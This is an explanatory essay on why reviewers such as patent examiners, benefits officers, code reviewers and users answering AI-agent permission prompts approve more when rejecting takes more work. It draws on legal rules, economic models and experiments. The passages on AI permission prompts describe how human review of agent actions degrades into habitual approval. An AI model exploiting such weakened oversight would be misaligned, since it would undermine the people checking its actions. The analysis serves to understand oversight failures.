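# Why reviewers drift toward approval when rejecting takes more work than accepting

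## What makes rejecting more work than accepting?

Many institutions have a person review requests before approving them. A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, a benefits officer decides whether a claimant is too disabled to work, and a programmer decides whether a colleague's change may enter a shared codebase. More recently, the user of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by running commands itself) decides whether the agent may take its next step. Rejecting and accepting seldom take the same amount of work. The difference in total work between them, including any later disputes, is the effort asymmetry. When rejecting takes more work, there may be a drift toward approval, which is a rise in acceptances caused by the extra work of rejecting rather than by better items.

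Patent examination shows where the extra work comes from. An examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reads an application, searches for earlier patents, publications and products that already disclose the invention (the "prior art"), and compares the results with the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the applicant would own. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Mark Lemley (2001) put the average total time an examiner spends on one application at eighteen hours, spread over two to three years.

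If she decides to say yes, she checks that the drawings and claims are in proper form and allows the application. She may add a note explaining why. Under USPTO's *Reasons for Allowance* (2024), a section of the examiners' manual, the note is optional and is for cases where the record does not already make her reasoning clear. The applicant has what he wanted, nobody else took part in the proceeding, and her work on the file is over.

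If she instead decides to reject the application, she needs a ground, because the federal appeals court for patent cases held in *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992) that the office bears the burden of showing that the applicant is not entitled to a patent. She also has to write up the rejection, because the U.S. Code's *Notice of rejection; reexamination* (2021) requires the office to state its reasons and supply information that helps the applicant judge whether to continue. If he does continue, with or without changing his claims, the office must examine the application again. According to Lemley, the applicant could refile the same application as often as he liked, even after a "final" rejection, so an examiner could be certain of finishing with it only by issuing the patent. Continuing applications of this general kind made up 28.4 percent of all filings in the 1990s, by a count that Lemley took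 from Quillen and Webster.

### The three parts of the extra work

Rejecting took the examiner more work than accepting because she had to find a ground for it, write reasons that would stand up to challenge, and handle the response.

Finding a ground for rejection is the least visible of these tasks. A reviewer who finds no problem can approve, whether the search took one hour or ten, but must find a ground to reject. The law professors Frakes and Wasserman argue that because the patent office presumes an application meets the requirements when it arrives, an examiner with too little time may review it only partially and grant a patent that should have been refused.

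The reasons for a rejection have to hold up when read by someone who wants them to be wrong, so writing them takes more care than writing a note to the file. The reviewer also doesn't know, when deciding, how much work the response will create. The expected extra work is roughly the chance that the rejected party will contest the decision multiplied by the hours the dispute would take, and an experienced reviewer can make a fair guess at both.

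| What the reviewer has in hand | Finding a ground | Writing reasons | Handling what comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patent application.** An examiner decides whether an inventor gets exclusive rights. | The office must show that the application fails, usually from earlier work. | Compulsory for a rejection, optional for an allowance. | The applicant replies or refiles, and the office examines again. |
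| **Disability claim.** A state examiner, and on appeal a judge, decides whether a person qualifies for benefits. | The evidence must fall short of the legal standard. | Both outcomes need reasons; a refusal must also set out the evidence. | Fresh reviewers, then a judge, then the courts. |
| **Pull request.** A programmer proposes a change to shared code and a colleague reviews it. | The reviewer needs a fault to point to. | Text is compulsory for requesting changes, not for approving. | The author revises and the reviewer looks again. |
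| **Permission prompt.** An AI agent asks its user to allow or refuse one action before it runs. | The user must work out what the action would do. | None. | The task is still undone, and the agent may need new directions. |

The extra work of rejecting varies across the four systems, and in places it is small. By regulation, the Social Security Administration gives reasons in every letter that tells a claimant about a disability decision, favorable or not. An unfavorable letter must add a "statement of the case" that sets out the evidence, but the agency's *DI 26530.001 General* (2013), an entry in its staff manual, tells staff to keep the notice brief, informal and untechnical. The extra writing at this stage is therefore part of a letter. The reviewer who wrote the refusal does not have to handle the dispute either, since the agency's *Notice of Reconsideration*, a form letter, promises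 a claimant who disagrees a hearing before someone who has not seen the case. A refusal may therefore create a lot of work for the agency but very little for the reviewer, and only the reviewer's own share can tempt them to approve.

GitHub, a service on which programmers keep and review shared code, requires reviewers to submit some text when they request changes but not when they approve, according to its *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*. Requesting changes can also create more work for the reviewer later, depending on the project's settings. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that where a project makes reviews compulsory, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the change until that same person returns and approves it. Without that setting, others can go ahead despite the request. Approving can lead to more work too, because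 a project may choose to cancel an approval whenever the author alters the code afterwards, and someone then has to review it again.

Unlike the other cases, a permission prompt takes no more typing to refuse than to allow. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code shows a prompt for a command that runs a set of tests, with four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this type; yes, and switch to a mode in which a classifier (an automatic filter) reviews actions in the user's place; and no. Two of the three yes options also spare the user later prompts. Answering no doesn't, and it leaves the task no further along. Any difference in effort comes from understanding the command and from what follows a refusal.

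### Why a refusal carries more duties

Much of this imbalance is deliberate. A refusal takes or withholds something from a particular person who can object, and the duties attached to it protect that person. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions, describes one such duty in *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023). Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written request must give prompt notice with a brief statement of the grounds. The rule applies only to denials, and it exempts those that explain themselves or merely affirm an earlier denial.

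Courts have justified such rules in several ways. In *Roelofs* (1980), a federal appeals court required military boards to explain why they refused to upgrade a veteran's discharge, partly on the theory that writing reasons makes officials focus on the purpose of the decision and reduces the influence of prejudice. Written reasons also make outside review possible. A judge has to determine whether the decision was rational and may consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so an official who leaves out the best argument cannot add it later. If the court finds the explanation inadequate, it typically sends the case back for the agency to decide again, so officials have good reason to draft refusals carefully.

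Courts decide how much procedure the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires by weighing the stakes for the private party, how much the procedure helps in reaching an accurate result, and the cost to the government, including the expense of hearings and written reasons. This test doesn't obviously account for a reviewer who grants a request to avoid that expense.

The burden is easy to overstate. The Supreme Court once accepted a single curt sentence as an adequate explanation for refusing a bank charter, and ACUS points out that most people who lose an informal decision cannot afford to go to court. A legal duty to give reasons shows that rejecting takes more work than accepting, but not how many more hours it takes.

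Appeals can also be one-sided, meaning that only the refused party has or uses the right to challenge a decision. In *Reforming Administrative Legal Review in Disability Insurance*, Warshawsky and Marchand (2015) explain that a judge's award of American disability benefits is final because the government cannot appeal it, whereas a claimant whom the judge turns down can go to an appeals council and then to the federal courts. They think judges award too much, but their description of the procedure does not depend on that view. An agency can add its own check where no opponent exists. They report that the Social Security Administration reviews half of state examiners' approvals before they take effect, though this check comes at an earlier stage than the judge's decision.

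### What an approval rate can and cannot tell

A reviewer can accept an item that deserves rejection (a wrongful acceptance) or reject one that deserves acceptance (a wrongful rejection). How often each mistake happens depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of items in the queue that deserve rejection. The catch rate is the share of those bad items that the reviewer rejects.

Neither can be read off the share of items approved. If 3 items in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97. A hopeless reviewer who passes all 3 bad items and refuses 3 good ones by mistake also approves 97. So does a reviewer who faces 20 bad items and catches only 3 of them, a catch rate of 15 percent. In general,

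approval rate = 1 − (b × c) − ((1 − b) × w),

where b is the base rate, c is the catch rate and w is the share of good items wrongly rejected. That is one known number and three unknown ones. The formula also shows how little an approval rate moves when bad items are rare. With a base rate of 3 percent and no wrongful rejections, a reviewer whose catch rate collapses from 100 percent to zero goes from approving 97 percent to approving everything.

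Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual. It concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The high approval rate could equally come from users who click without reading or from careful users whose agents rarely ask for anything objectionable.

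Later outcomes are only limited evidence of how often reviewers wrongly accept. Lemley reports that courts struck down 46 percent of the patents whose validity they finally decided. That rate may not hold for other patents, because by his estimate owners or challengers litigate at most about 2 percent of patents, and they do not pick them at random. Estimating the share of bad items a reviewer catches requires knowing the right answers independently of the reviewer, for instance by planting bad items in the queue or by having a second person with ample time decide the same files.

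### Telling the drift from tiredness, over-trust and leniency

Suppose a study does establish that reviewers let through too many bad items. The cost of rejecting is still only one candidate explanation.

Some reviewers are more generous than others. Warshawsky and Marchand calculate that judges hearing disability appeals, who all apply the same law, had an average approval rate of 54 percent in 2014, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This general leniency is a trait of the reviewer and should not change when refusing takes more work, so comparing each reviewer with themselves over time removes its effect. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through promotions that cut their time per application roughly in half, and found that grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Comparing busy reviewers with idle ones is much less reliable, because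 lenient reviewers may choose heavier workloads. Warshawsky and Marchand cite an analysis by Nakosteen and Zimmer of about 1,500 disability judges, in which the lenient judges tended to take on the large caseloads.

Tiredness, unlike the effort of rejecting, builds up over a run of decisions and lifts after a rest, even if each answer always takes the same amount of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention after many prompts. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports on its blog an Anthropic test in which people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Tiredness would produce a fall like that, but it cannot explain why people let through more than four in five dangerous commands early in the session. The effort of rejecting might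 account for some of those approvals, and so might failure to recognize the danger.

Over-trust in a machine's advice means accepting an item because a system that seems competent recommends it. Reversing the recommendation on the same items can distinguish over-trust from avoiding work. A reviewer who over-trusts the system will follow it as readily when it recommends refusal as when it recommends approval, while one who is avoiding work will follow it more readily when it recommends the answer that takes less work. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary use of permission prompts, because an agent that asks for approval has, in effect, recommended the action.

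The most direct evidence for the drift would come from changing only how much work a rejection takes. For example, some reviewers, chosen at random, could pick their reasons from a prepared list while the others write them out. If effort is what holds rejections down, the reviewers with the list should reject more bad items starting with the first file of the morning, before anyone is tired, and whether or not they have seen a machine's recommendation. Cutting reviewing time is a less precise test because it leaves reviewers less time both to find grounds for rejection and to write them up, so a rise in approvals could come from either effect.

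## How does a time budget turn extra work into extra approvals?

Most reviewers have a time budget, meaning a limited number of hours for a given number of items. The limit may come from a quota, a backlog, or impatience, as when someone wants an AI agent to get on with a task. The time a rejection takes must then come from other items or from the reviewer's free time. A reviewer with no queue or deadline could do the extra work of rejecting and still decide each item on its merits.

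A tight time budget can lead to more approvals in at least four ways. Reviewers may demand stronger evidence before they reject, lack the hours to reject every bad item they find, stop looking for defects too early, or give in to avoid a complaint. These lead to different mistakes and call for different remedies, so this section works through each with numbers, which are illustrative unless a source is named.

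### Asking for more certainty

Suppose a reviewer has read a file and thinks it is bad with probability p. Accepting a bad file causes a loss L_A, and rejecting a good one causes a loss L_R. Both losses are measured by how much they matter to her, which may be less than they matter to the public. Rejecting takes her D more hours than accepting, including the time she expects to spend on any dispute.

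One more hour is worth m to her, which economists call the shadow price of her time. It is zero when she has hours to spare and rises as her time budget tightens.

If she accepts, her expected loss is p × L_A. If she rejects, it is (1 − p) × L_R for the chance that she is wrong, plus m × D for the extra hours, which she spends whether she is right or not. Rejecting is the better choice for her only when

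p > (L_R + mD) / (L_A + L_R).

The right-hand side is her rejection threshold, or how sure she must be that an item is bad before she rejects it. Suppose both losses equal 1 and rejecting takes 2 extra hours. With time to spare (m = 0), the threshold is 0.5, so she rejects anything that is more likely bad than good. The threshold rises to 0.7 at m = 0.2 and 0.9 at m = 0.4. At m = 0.5 it reaches 1, and she rejects nothing, not even an item she knows is bad, because the two extra hours are worth as much to her as avoiding the harm of approving it.

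The formula multiplies the extra hours a rejection takes by the value of an hour of the reviewer's time, so there is no drift if either is zero. Even very laborious rejections would cause none if reviewers had time to spare, nor would a shortage of time if approving and rejecting took equally long. This leads to a testable prediction that cutting reviewers' time should raise approvals most where rejecting takes the most extra work.

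The size of the losses also matters. If both were 10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise only from 0.5 to 0.54, even at m = 0.4. The two hours would therefore have little effect on the decision of a reviewer who cares a great deal about the outcome.

A higher threshold for rejection also reduces wrongful rejections. If ten items each have a 0.6 probability of being bad, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 rejects all ten, four of them wrongly on average. At a threshold of 0.7 she accepts all ten, which avoids those four wrongful rejections but adds six wrongful acceptances. She can still tell good items from bad as well as before, and has only changed what she does when unsure. Her decisions on items with a probability of 0.05 or 0.98 stay the same, so a queue of clear-cut cases should show little drift however busy she is.

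Some of this drift toward approval may be sensible, since time spent on a doubtful rejection is taken from other files. It does harm when the reviewer feels the lost hours much more than the loss from a wrongful acceptance, because that loss falls on people she will never meet.

### Running out of hours

A reviewer who doesn't mind the work may still have to accept bad items. Suppose accepting takes half an hour, rejecting takes two hours, and she must decide every item in a queue of 100. If she rejects a share x of them, her average time per item is 0.5 + 1.5x hours. With one hour per item she can reject at most 33, and with 0.8 hours at most 20. If 40 items deserve rejection, she must accept at least 7 bad ones in the first case and 20 in the second, even if she can recognize all 40 immediately.

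| Hours per item | Most rejections in 100, at 2 hours each | Bad items that must pass, out of 40 | Most rejections in 100, at 1.5 hours each | Bad items that must pass, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 33 | 7 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 34 | 10 | 30 |

Every item takes at least half an hour, so only the time beyond that can go to rejecting. Cutting the budget by a fifth, from 1 hour per item to 0.8, therefore removes about two-fifths of the possible rejections. Shortening a rejection from 2 hours to 1.5 lets a reviewer with a budget of one hour per item reject all 40 bad items.

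This kind of shortage should show up in the records as a ceiling on rejections. If 50 items deserve rejection instead of 40, the reviewer still rejects only 33. Her approval rate stays at 67 percent, but she approves ten more bad items.

A ceiling can also make an obvious remedy backfire. Suppose a manager tries to discourage careless approvals by adding a checklist that lengthens each approval from 0.5 to 0.8 hours, but keeps the budget at one hour per item. Rejecting now takes less extra work compared with approving, so by the threshold formula the reviewer should reject more, as long as she values her time the same. But the longer approvals leave her fewer hours for rejecting, and she can now reject at most 16 items.

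In practice, a reviewer at the ceiling would reject the worst items first, which amounts to raising her threshold for rejection until the number of rejections fits her hours. The weight she puts on time, m, is then whatever value brings rejections down to 33, and it doesn't measure how hardworking she is. The ceiling holds only if she must decide every item. If an office lets its queue grow, or its staff work unpaid evenings, the shortage of time leads to a backlog or tired staff instead of extra approvals.

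### Stopping the search too soon

Both calculations so far assumed that the reviewer can judge an item easily. In many jobs, though, reviewers spend most of their time looking for defects. If they must presume that an item has no defect unless they find one, as patent examiners must, they accept it when they run out of time to look.

Suppose that a search of s hours finds the defect in a bad item with probability 1 − exp(−0.1s). Each further hour then has the same chance, just under 10 percent, of finding a defect not yet found. A 19-hour search, close to the 18 hours that Lemley gives for a whole patent application, finds 85 percent of defects, and a 15-hour search finds 78 percent. If 40 items in 100 are bad, about 6 of them are approved after the longer search and about 9 after the shorter one.

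The reviewer in this example need not be reluctant. After 15 hours of finding nothing, the probability that the item is bad drops from 40 percent to about 13 percent, so accepting it is reasonable given her evidence. If she rejects only for real defects, the shorter search adds wrongful acceptances without removing any wrongful rejections, whereas a higher threshold for rejection would do both. Counting both kinds of mistake could therefore distinguish a shorter search from a higher threshold.

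They also have different remedies. A ready-made form for writing rejections lowers the threshold and raises the ceiling, since both depend on how long a rejection takes. It doesn't help the reviewer find defects unless she spends the time she saves on searching. Better search tools or more time would help with that directly. The starting presumption also matters, because if the applicant had to prove that the item was good, a search that ended early would lead to rejection.

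### Giving in to avoid a complaint

Besides taking more of the reviewer's time, a rejection may lead the person she turns down to complain about her. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) analyzed what happens when only one side complains.

In his model, an official decides whether a client gets a benefit. Half of all clients deserve it. The official's judgment is right with probability q, which is higher if she makes an effort. The client knows whether he deserves the benefit but wants it either way. Her superiors can learn the truth only through a costly investigation, and they penalize her if it shows she was wrong.

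Clients complain when a reviewer wrongly refuses them, so her superiors know which refusals to check. But clients keep quiet when she wrongly approves them, so her superiors can find those mistakes only by spot-checking uncontested approvals.

Now take an official who believes that the client in front of her does not qualify. If she refuses him, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, and in that case he complains and her superiors investigate with some probability r_c. If she approves him, she is wrong with probability q, nobody complains, and a spot check catches her with probability r_s. She has reason to refuse honestly only if

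(1 − q) × r_c ≤ q × r_s.

Suppose a reviewer's judgment is right 80 percent of the time, and her superiors investigate every complaint and one in five uncontested approvals. If she thinks a client does not qualify, she has a 20 percent chance of being penalized if she refuses and the client complains, but only a 16 percent chance if she approves. She is therefore safer approving a client she is 80 percent sure does not qualify.

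A cost-conscious agency might well choose the one-in-five rate. In one of Prendergast's examples, the cost of investigating rises with the square of how often the agency investigates. An agency that cared only about correcting errors cheaply would then investigate every complaint and check uncontested approvals at a rate of 1 − q, which here is one in five. At those rates, any official who sometimes makes mistakes is better off giving in.

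An agency that wants honest refusals and real effort from its staff therefore has to check in a way that looks inefficient. Prendergast shows that it will ignore some legitimate complaints and check more uncontested approvals than the errors among them would justify. For an official who is right 80 percent of the time, his formulas have the agency investigate about 95 percent of complaints and 24 percent of uncontested approvals. Both changes hurt clients, because the agency corrects fewer wrongful refusals and takes back more wrongful approvals. This is what he means by oversight biased against consumers. On these numbers, the share of clients who end up with the benefit falls only slightly, from 58 percent to just over 57.

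Overall, the agency rejects more often than it would if its officials were not tempted to approve. A low approval rate can therefore coexist with strong pressure on individual officials to approve, since the agency may already have adjusted its checks to resist that pressure. The drift toward approval should appear mainly where complaints began to matter more and nobody adjusted the checks on approvals.

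Prendergast explains slow decisions in a similar way. An official who takes longer gathers more information and becomes more confident in her decision, so she worries less about a complaint. Suppose the agency still investigates every complaint and one in five uncontested approvals, but the official has had enough time to be right 85 percent of the time. She now has a 15 percent chance of a penalty if she honestly refuses and a 17 percent chance if she gives in, so she refuses. When officials would otherwise give in, an agency that wants them to make an effort will let decisions take longer than the gain in accuracy alone would justify. The same reasoning implies that giving an official less time can make her more likely to approve, even if a refusal takes no longer to write, because she is less sure that a refusal would survive an investigation.

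Prendergast argues that this one-sidedness is inherent in the official's job. If clients claimed only what they should have, the agency could let them decide for themselves and would need no official. In an earlier companion paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) found that client feedback improves decisions when clients want what the agency wants, but can make them worse when they don't.

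Prendergast's model accounts for an official's fear of a penalty but not for hours of work. It also assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth, which rules out baseless complaints. If refused clients complained regardless, even a correct refusal would bring the official extra work, and giving in would presumably be even more attractive. He thinks the model fits best where the people who lose from a wrongful approval don't know about it or have no organized voice. It fits badly where someone on the other side can object, as a crime victim can when the police fail to arrest a suspect.

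Prendergast (2021) tested the idea in *Drive and Wave* by studying the Los Angeles Police Department, which tightened its oversight of officers in 1998 after the Rampart scandal and relaxed it in late 2002. Here the suspect is the client, an arrest is a refusal, and driving past is an approval. Officers called the practice "drive and wave." Arrests relative to crimes fell by 40 percent after the tightening and returned to their original level after the relaxation. Arrests for narcotics and prostitution, where there is usually no victim to complain about inaction, fell by almost 50 percent and then recovered. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which works in neighboring areas, saw no such change.

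The recovery and the comparison with the sheriff's officers make it hard to blame a general trend in crime or policing. But the figures don't show how many of the missing arrests would have been justified, and some of the decline may have been an improvement. Officers also faced a far greater threat than most reviewers do. In the 2003 article, Prendergast reports that the department had suspended or fired more than 10 percent of its officers since January 1998, compared with less than 0.05 percent a year before. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, recommends giving victims a part in police oversight, which would let someone complain about leniency too.

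### Does the effort of answering change the answer?

The threshold formula assumes that people weigh the work an answer requires against the evidence for it. Several experiments have tested this by making one answer take more work than the other while keeping the question the same.

Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017), in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, used a purely visual judgment. Participants held a robotic handle in each hand and watched a cloud of moving dots. They pushed the left handle if the dots seemed to drift left and the right handle if they seemed to drift right. The researchers gradually increased one handle's resistance to 1.8 times the other's, in steps so small that most participants never noticed, and analyzed data only from those who hadn't noticed.

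In the first experiment, the left handle was stiffer than the right. Participants came to need about 4 percentage points more of the dots moving left before they answered "left" as often as "right." In a later experiment, participants alternated between pushing the handles and answering aloud. Their spoken answers also shifted away from the side with the stiffer handle, by 3 points compared with 7 for the handles, even though saying "left" took no more effort than saying "right."

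The results suggest that people wanted more evidence before giving the laborious answer, rather than that they saw the dots differently. In a fourth experiment, participants became more cautious about reporting motion toward the laborious side but were no worse at detecting it. The response times also best fit a model in which people start closer to the easy answer and so need less evidence to reach it. This is very close to a raised rejection threshold.

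The four experiments had only 45 participants in total, and in the fourth the effect on spoken answers weakened within seconds. But other laboratories have found the same kind of bias. In *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, slight differences in how awkward a movement was shifted answers about as much as having an extra 6.6 percent of the dots move toward the easy side. This made participants do worse at their task, even though nobody had asked them to save effort. *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* extended the finding to still images but found no sign that some people are consistently more prone to the bias than others.

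In surveys, saying no often takes less work than saying yes, because a yes to a filter question, such as whether a household bought a certain kind of product, leads to a string of follow-up questions. Earlier studies had found that people say yes less often when the follow-ups come straight after each filter question than when the interviewer asks all the filter questions first. This could mean that people learn to say no to shorten the interview, or that they say yes too readily when the filter questions all come first. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, compared the answers in a telephone survey with administrative records and found strong support for the first explanation and less for the second.

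People in these surveys therefore moved toward whichever answer was less work, even when that meant falsely answering no. Eckman and colleagues found that this does not always occur. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, reports that answer quality tended to improve among more than 10,000 people who took the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey four times, even though they could have learned which answers bring more questions.

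Much larger shifts appear in decisions that people barely care about. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) studied pop-ups that ask website visitors for permission to track them. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted such pop-ups into the sites they visited in daily life. Some versions had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others had only the accept button there, so refusing meant opening another page. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the site and by 23 points for banners that did not.

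The extra work of refusing was a click or two. Participants who always accepted said they didn't much care about privacy and wanted the window gone, while one person refused every time, however many clicks it took. But removing the reject button from the first page may have worked partly by hiding the option to refuse. Only 6.9 percent of the interactions went past the first page, and some participants felt the pop-up had forced them to accept, although the researchers had explained beforehand how the pop-ups worked. Adding lists of purposes or tracking companies to the first page also lowered consent by 8 to 20 points, even though accepting still took one click. The 22 or 23 points are therefore better read as the combined effect of making refusal more work and making it less visible.

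The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated. The only right answer to each pop-up was the person's own preference, so the study could not measure wrongful acceptances as such.

A third experiment comes much closer to review work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Everyone judged each figure correct or incorrect. Some workers, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value whenever they answered "incorrect." The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

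Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, as should happen when the threshold for rejecting is higher. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 percent against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the workers.

Beck and colleagues emphasize the errors that slipped through, which are what matter for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors. But the requirement also seems to have stopped some unfounded rejections, perhaps because a worker who went back to the table for the right value found that the figure was already correct. The court in *Roelofs* expected a similar effect from making officials write down their reasons. When wrongful rejections do as much harm as wrongful acceptances, requiring a little extra work to reject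 may not reduce accuracy.

The researchers call the tendency weak, and other things affected the results more. Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Workers who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, although under the threshold formula, people with more at stake in being right should be less sensitive to effort. The bonus was only £0.75, and the researchers suspect it may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

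### From laboratory tasks to professional reviewers

The size of these effects does not carry over to professional reviewers, because in the threshold formula the shift depends on the value of the extra hours relative to the losses from a wrong decision. Refusing a cookie takes a click or two, and accepting one does the user little immediate harm. A patent examiner or benefits officer may face hours of extra work, but a mistake also has much greater consequences, and supervisors may be checking. The drift in such a job could be larger or smaller than in the experiments, depending on which increases more, the value of the extra time or the losses from a mistake.

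Professionals also have years to learn which decisions create more work for them later. This could make them more sensitive to the effort of rejecting than someone who has held a stiff handle for an hour, or it could give them routines for writing rejections quickly.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues is the best guide because it had known right answers, random assignment and a task that resembles clerical checking. Given its results, it is reasonable to expect that adding work to one choice will change some decisions in ordinary review, mostly the doubtful ones. The results can't show how many, because workers spent about a minute on each table and the extra work was typing one number.

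None of these experiments changed how many hours people had for a fixed queue or let a disappointed applicant complain. They support the idea that effort raises the rejection threshold, but they don't test the ceiling on rejections or the shortened search. Testing those requires data from a workplace where the hours per item changed while the work stayed the same.

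## Do patent examiners grant more when they have less time to refuse?

Each time the USPTO promotes an examiner to a higher pay grade, it gives her roughly 10 to 15 percent less time per application, while the law and the kind of application she receives stay the same. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study the effect of review time and found that examiners grant substantially more patents when they have less of it. Whether this increase amounts to a drift toward approval depends on what else a promotion changes and on whether examiners should have refused the extra patents.

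### What a rejection requires

An examiner who runs out of time without a ground for rejection must allow the application, and some grounds take much more work to establish than others. She only needs to read the application to object that its description is too vague. To reject a claim as not new, she has to find one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, she has to find earlier documents that together cover it and explain why someone skilled in the field would have combined them.

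Rejections are nevertheless routine. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, 72 percent of applications drew at least one obviousness rejection, yet 68 percent ended in a patent. Typically, the examiner rejects some claims in her first letter (the "first office action"), the applicant narrows them or argues back, and the examiner then allows the application or issues a final rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can give up, appeal to a board within the office, or pay for continued examination. Few examiners can be avoiding rejections altogether, so any temptation to approve is more likely to affect how thorough the first letter is and how readily the examiner gives way after the applicant responds.

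### Which outcomes earn credit

The USPTO measures an examiner's output in units called counts. The first office action earns 1.25 counts and each later step earns at most 0.5, according to *Intellectual Property*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office. Each application is worth two counts in total, according to the slides in USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). The examiner receives the last portion when they allow the application or the applicant abandons it.

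If a rejection persuades the applicant to give up, the examiner gets credit for closing the file and has no more work to do on it. The simplest suspicion, that examiners get credit only for granting patents, is therefore wrong.

Allowing has a different advantage because the examiner's credit is fixed however many hours she spends. Suppose the office allots her 20 hours for an application, or 10 hours per count. If she allows it in the first action after 13 hours, she gets 20 hours' worth of credit and has 7 hours left for other files. If she rejects it and the applicant contests the rejection, the remaining 0.75 counts are worth only 7.5 hours, which must cover reading his reply, writing the next letter and handling any further steps. As GAO points out, she earns no more credit for dealing with a long reply from the applicant than with a short one.

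In October 2025, the patent office reduced the credit examiners get for applications containing claims that another country's patent office had already found allowable. It cut the credit from 2 counts to 1.5 to reflect the work involved. Examiners allow these applications in the first action about twice as often as others.

Continued examination could reverse the incentive. If each new round earned generous credit, an examiner could reject, wait for the applicant to pay for another round, and collect more counts on an invention she already knew. The USPTO slides don't list the credit for such a round. Frakes and Wasserman note that the office records one older form of refiling, the continuation application, as an abandonment followed by a new application. If the count system did the same, rejecting may sometimes have earned more counts than allowing. But that incentive would push a busy examiner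 toward rejecting, so it can't explain a rise in grants.

A busy examiner might also quickly write a vague rejection to get credit for a first action. Frakes and Wasserman doubt that this is common, because an allowance is still quicker to write and a weak rejection encourages the applicant to reply, which leaves her more work later. Her supervisors may also notice that the rejection is weak.

Lax quality checks give patent examiners less reason to fear the consequences of a wrongful acceptance. GAO found that supervisors need not choose at random which work they check and can leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. Examiners can pass their quality evaluation even if every piece of work the supervisor reviewed contained an error. In GAO's focus groups, nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners said they put output ahead of quality. According to Patent Progress' *GAO report confirms systemic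 patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025), examiners get bonuses for output and timeliness but none for quality. In the threshold formula, the examiner's personal loss from accepting a bad item is therefore small, so the extra hours a rejection takes weigh more.

### What happened after promotions

Frakes and Wasserman collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. They used freedom-of-information requests to get staff rosters showing each examiner's grade and years of service. Their main analysis covers about 1.16 million applications and nearly 9,000 examiners.

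Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so a newly promoted examiner should not receive better inventions than before. The analysis compares each examiner with herself at other grades and adjusts for office-wide changes from year to year.

The table gives the hours allotted in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The other columns show changes in percentage points compared with grade GS-7, the lowest in the analysis.

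| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate | Grant rate, allowing for years of service | Chance that Europe and Japan also granted the patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −2.4 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
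| GS-13, may sign first actions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −6.5 |
| GS-14, may sign everything alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −7.0 |

From GS-7 to GS-14, the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treats experience. The rise appears in all 37 technical fields, although in a few of them grants dipped after the first promotion. When Frakes and Wasserman followed only examiners who were promoted all the way from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period, they found a rise of 10.4 points.

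Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as one at GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. In a separate calculation based on hours instead of grades, doubling everyone's time was associated with a fall of 9 to 24 percentage points. That range is wide, and permanently doubling time across the whole office would be a much bigger change than any single promotion.

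To judge the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply broadly similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices granted 44 percent of these patents. Patents issued by examiners at pay grade GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those issued at GS-7. An earlier version of the article, Frakes and Wasserman (2014), used different measures of quality and found that patents issued after an examiner's promotion were generally renewed less often and cited less by later patents.

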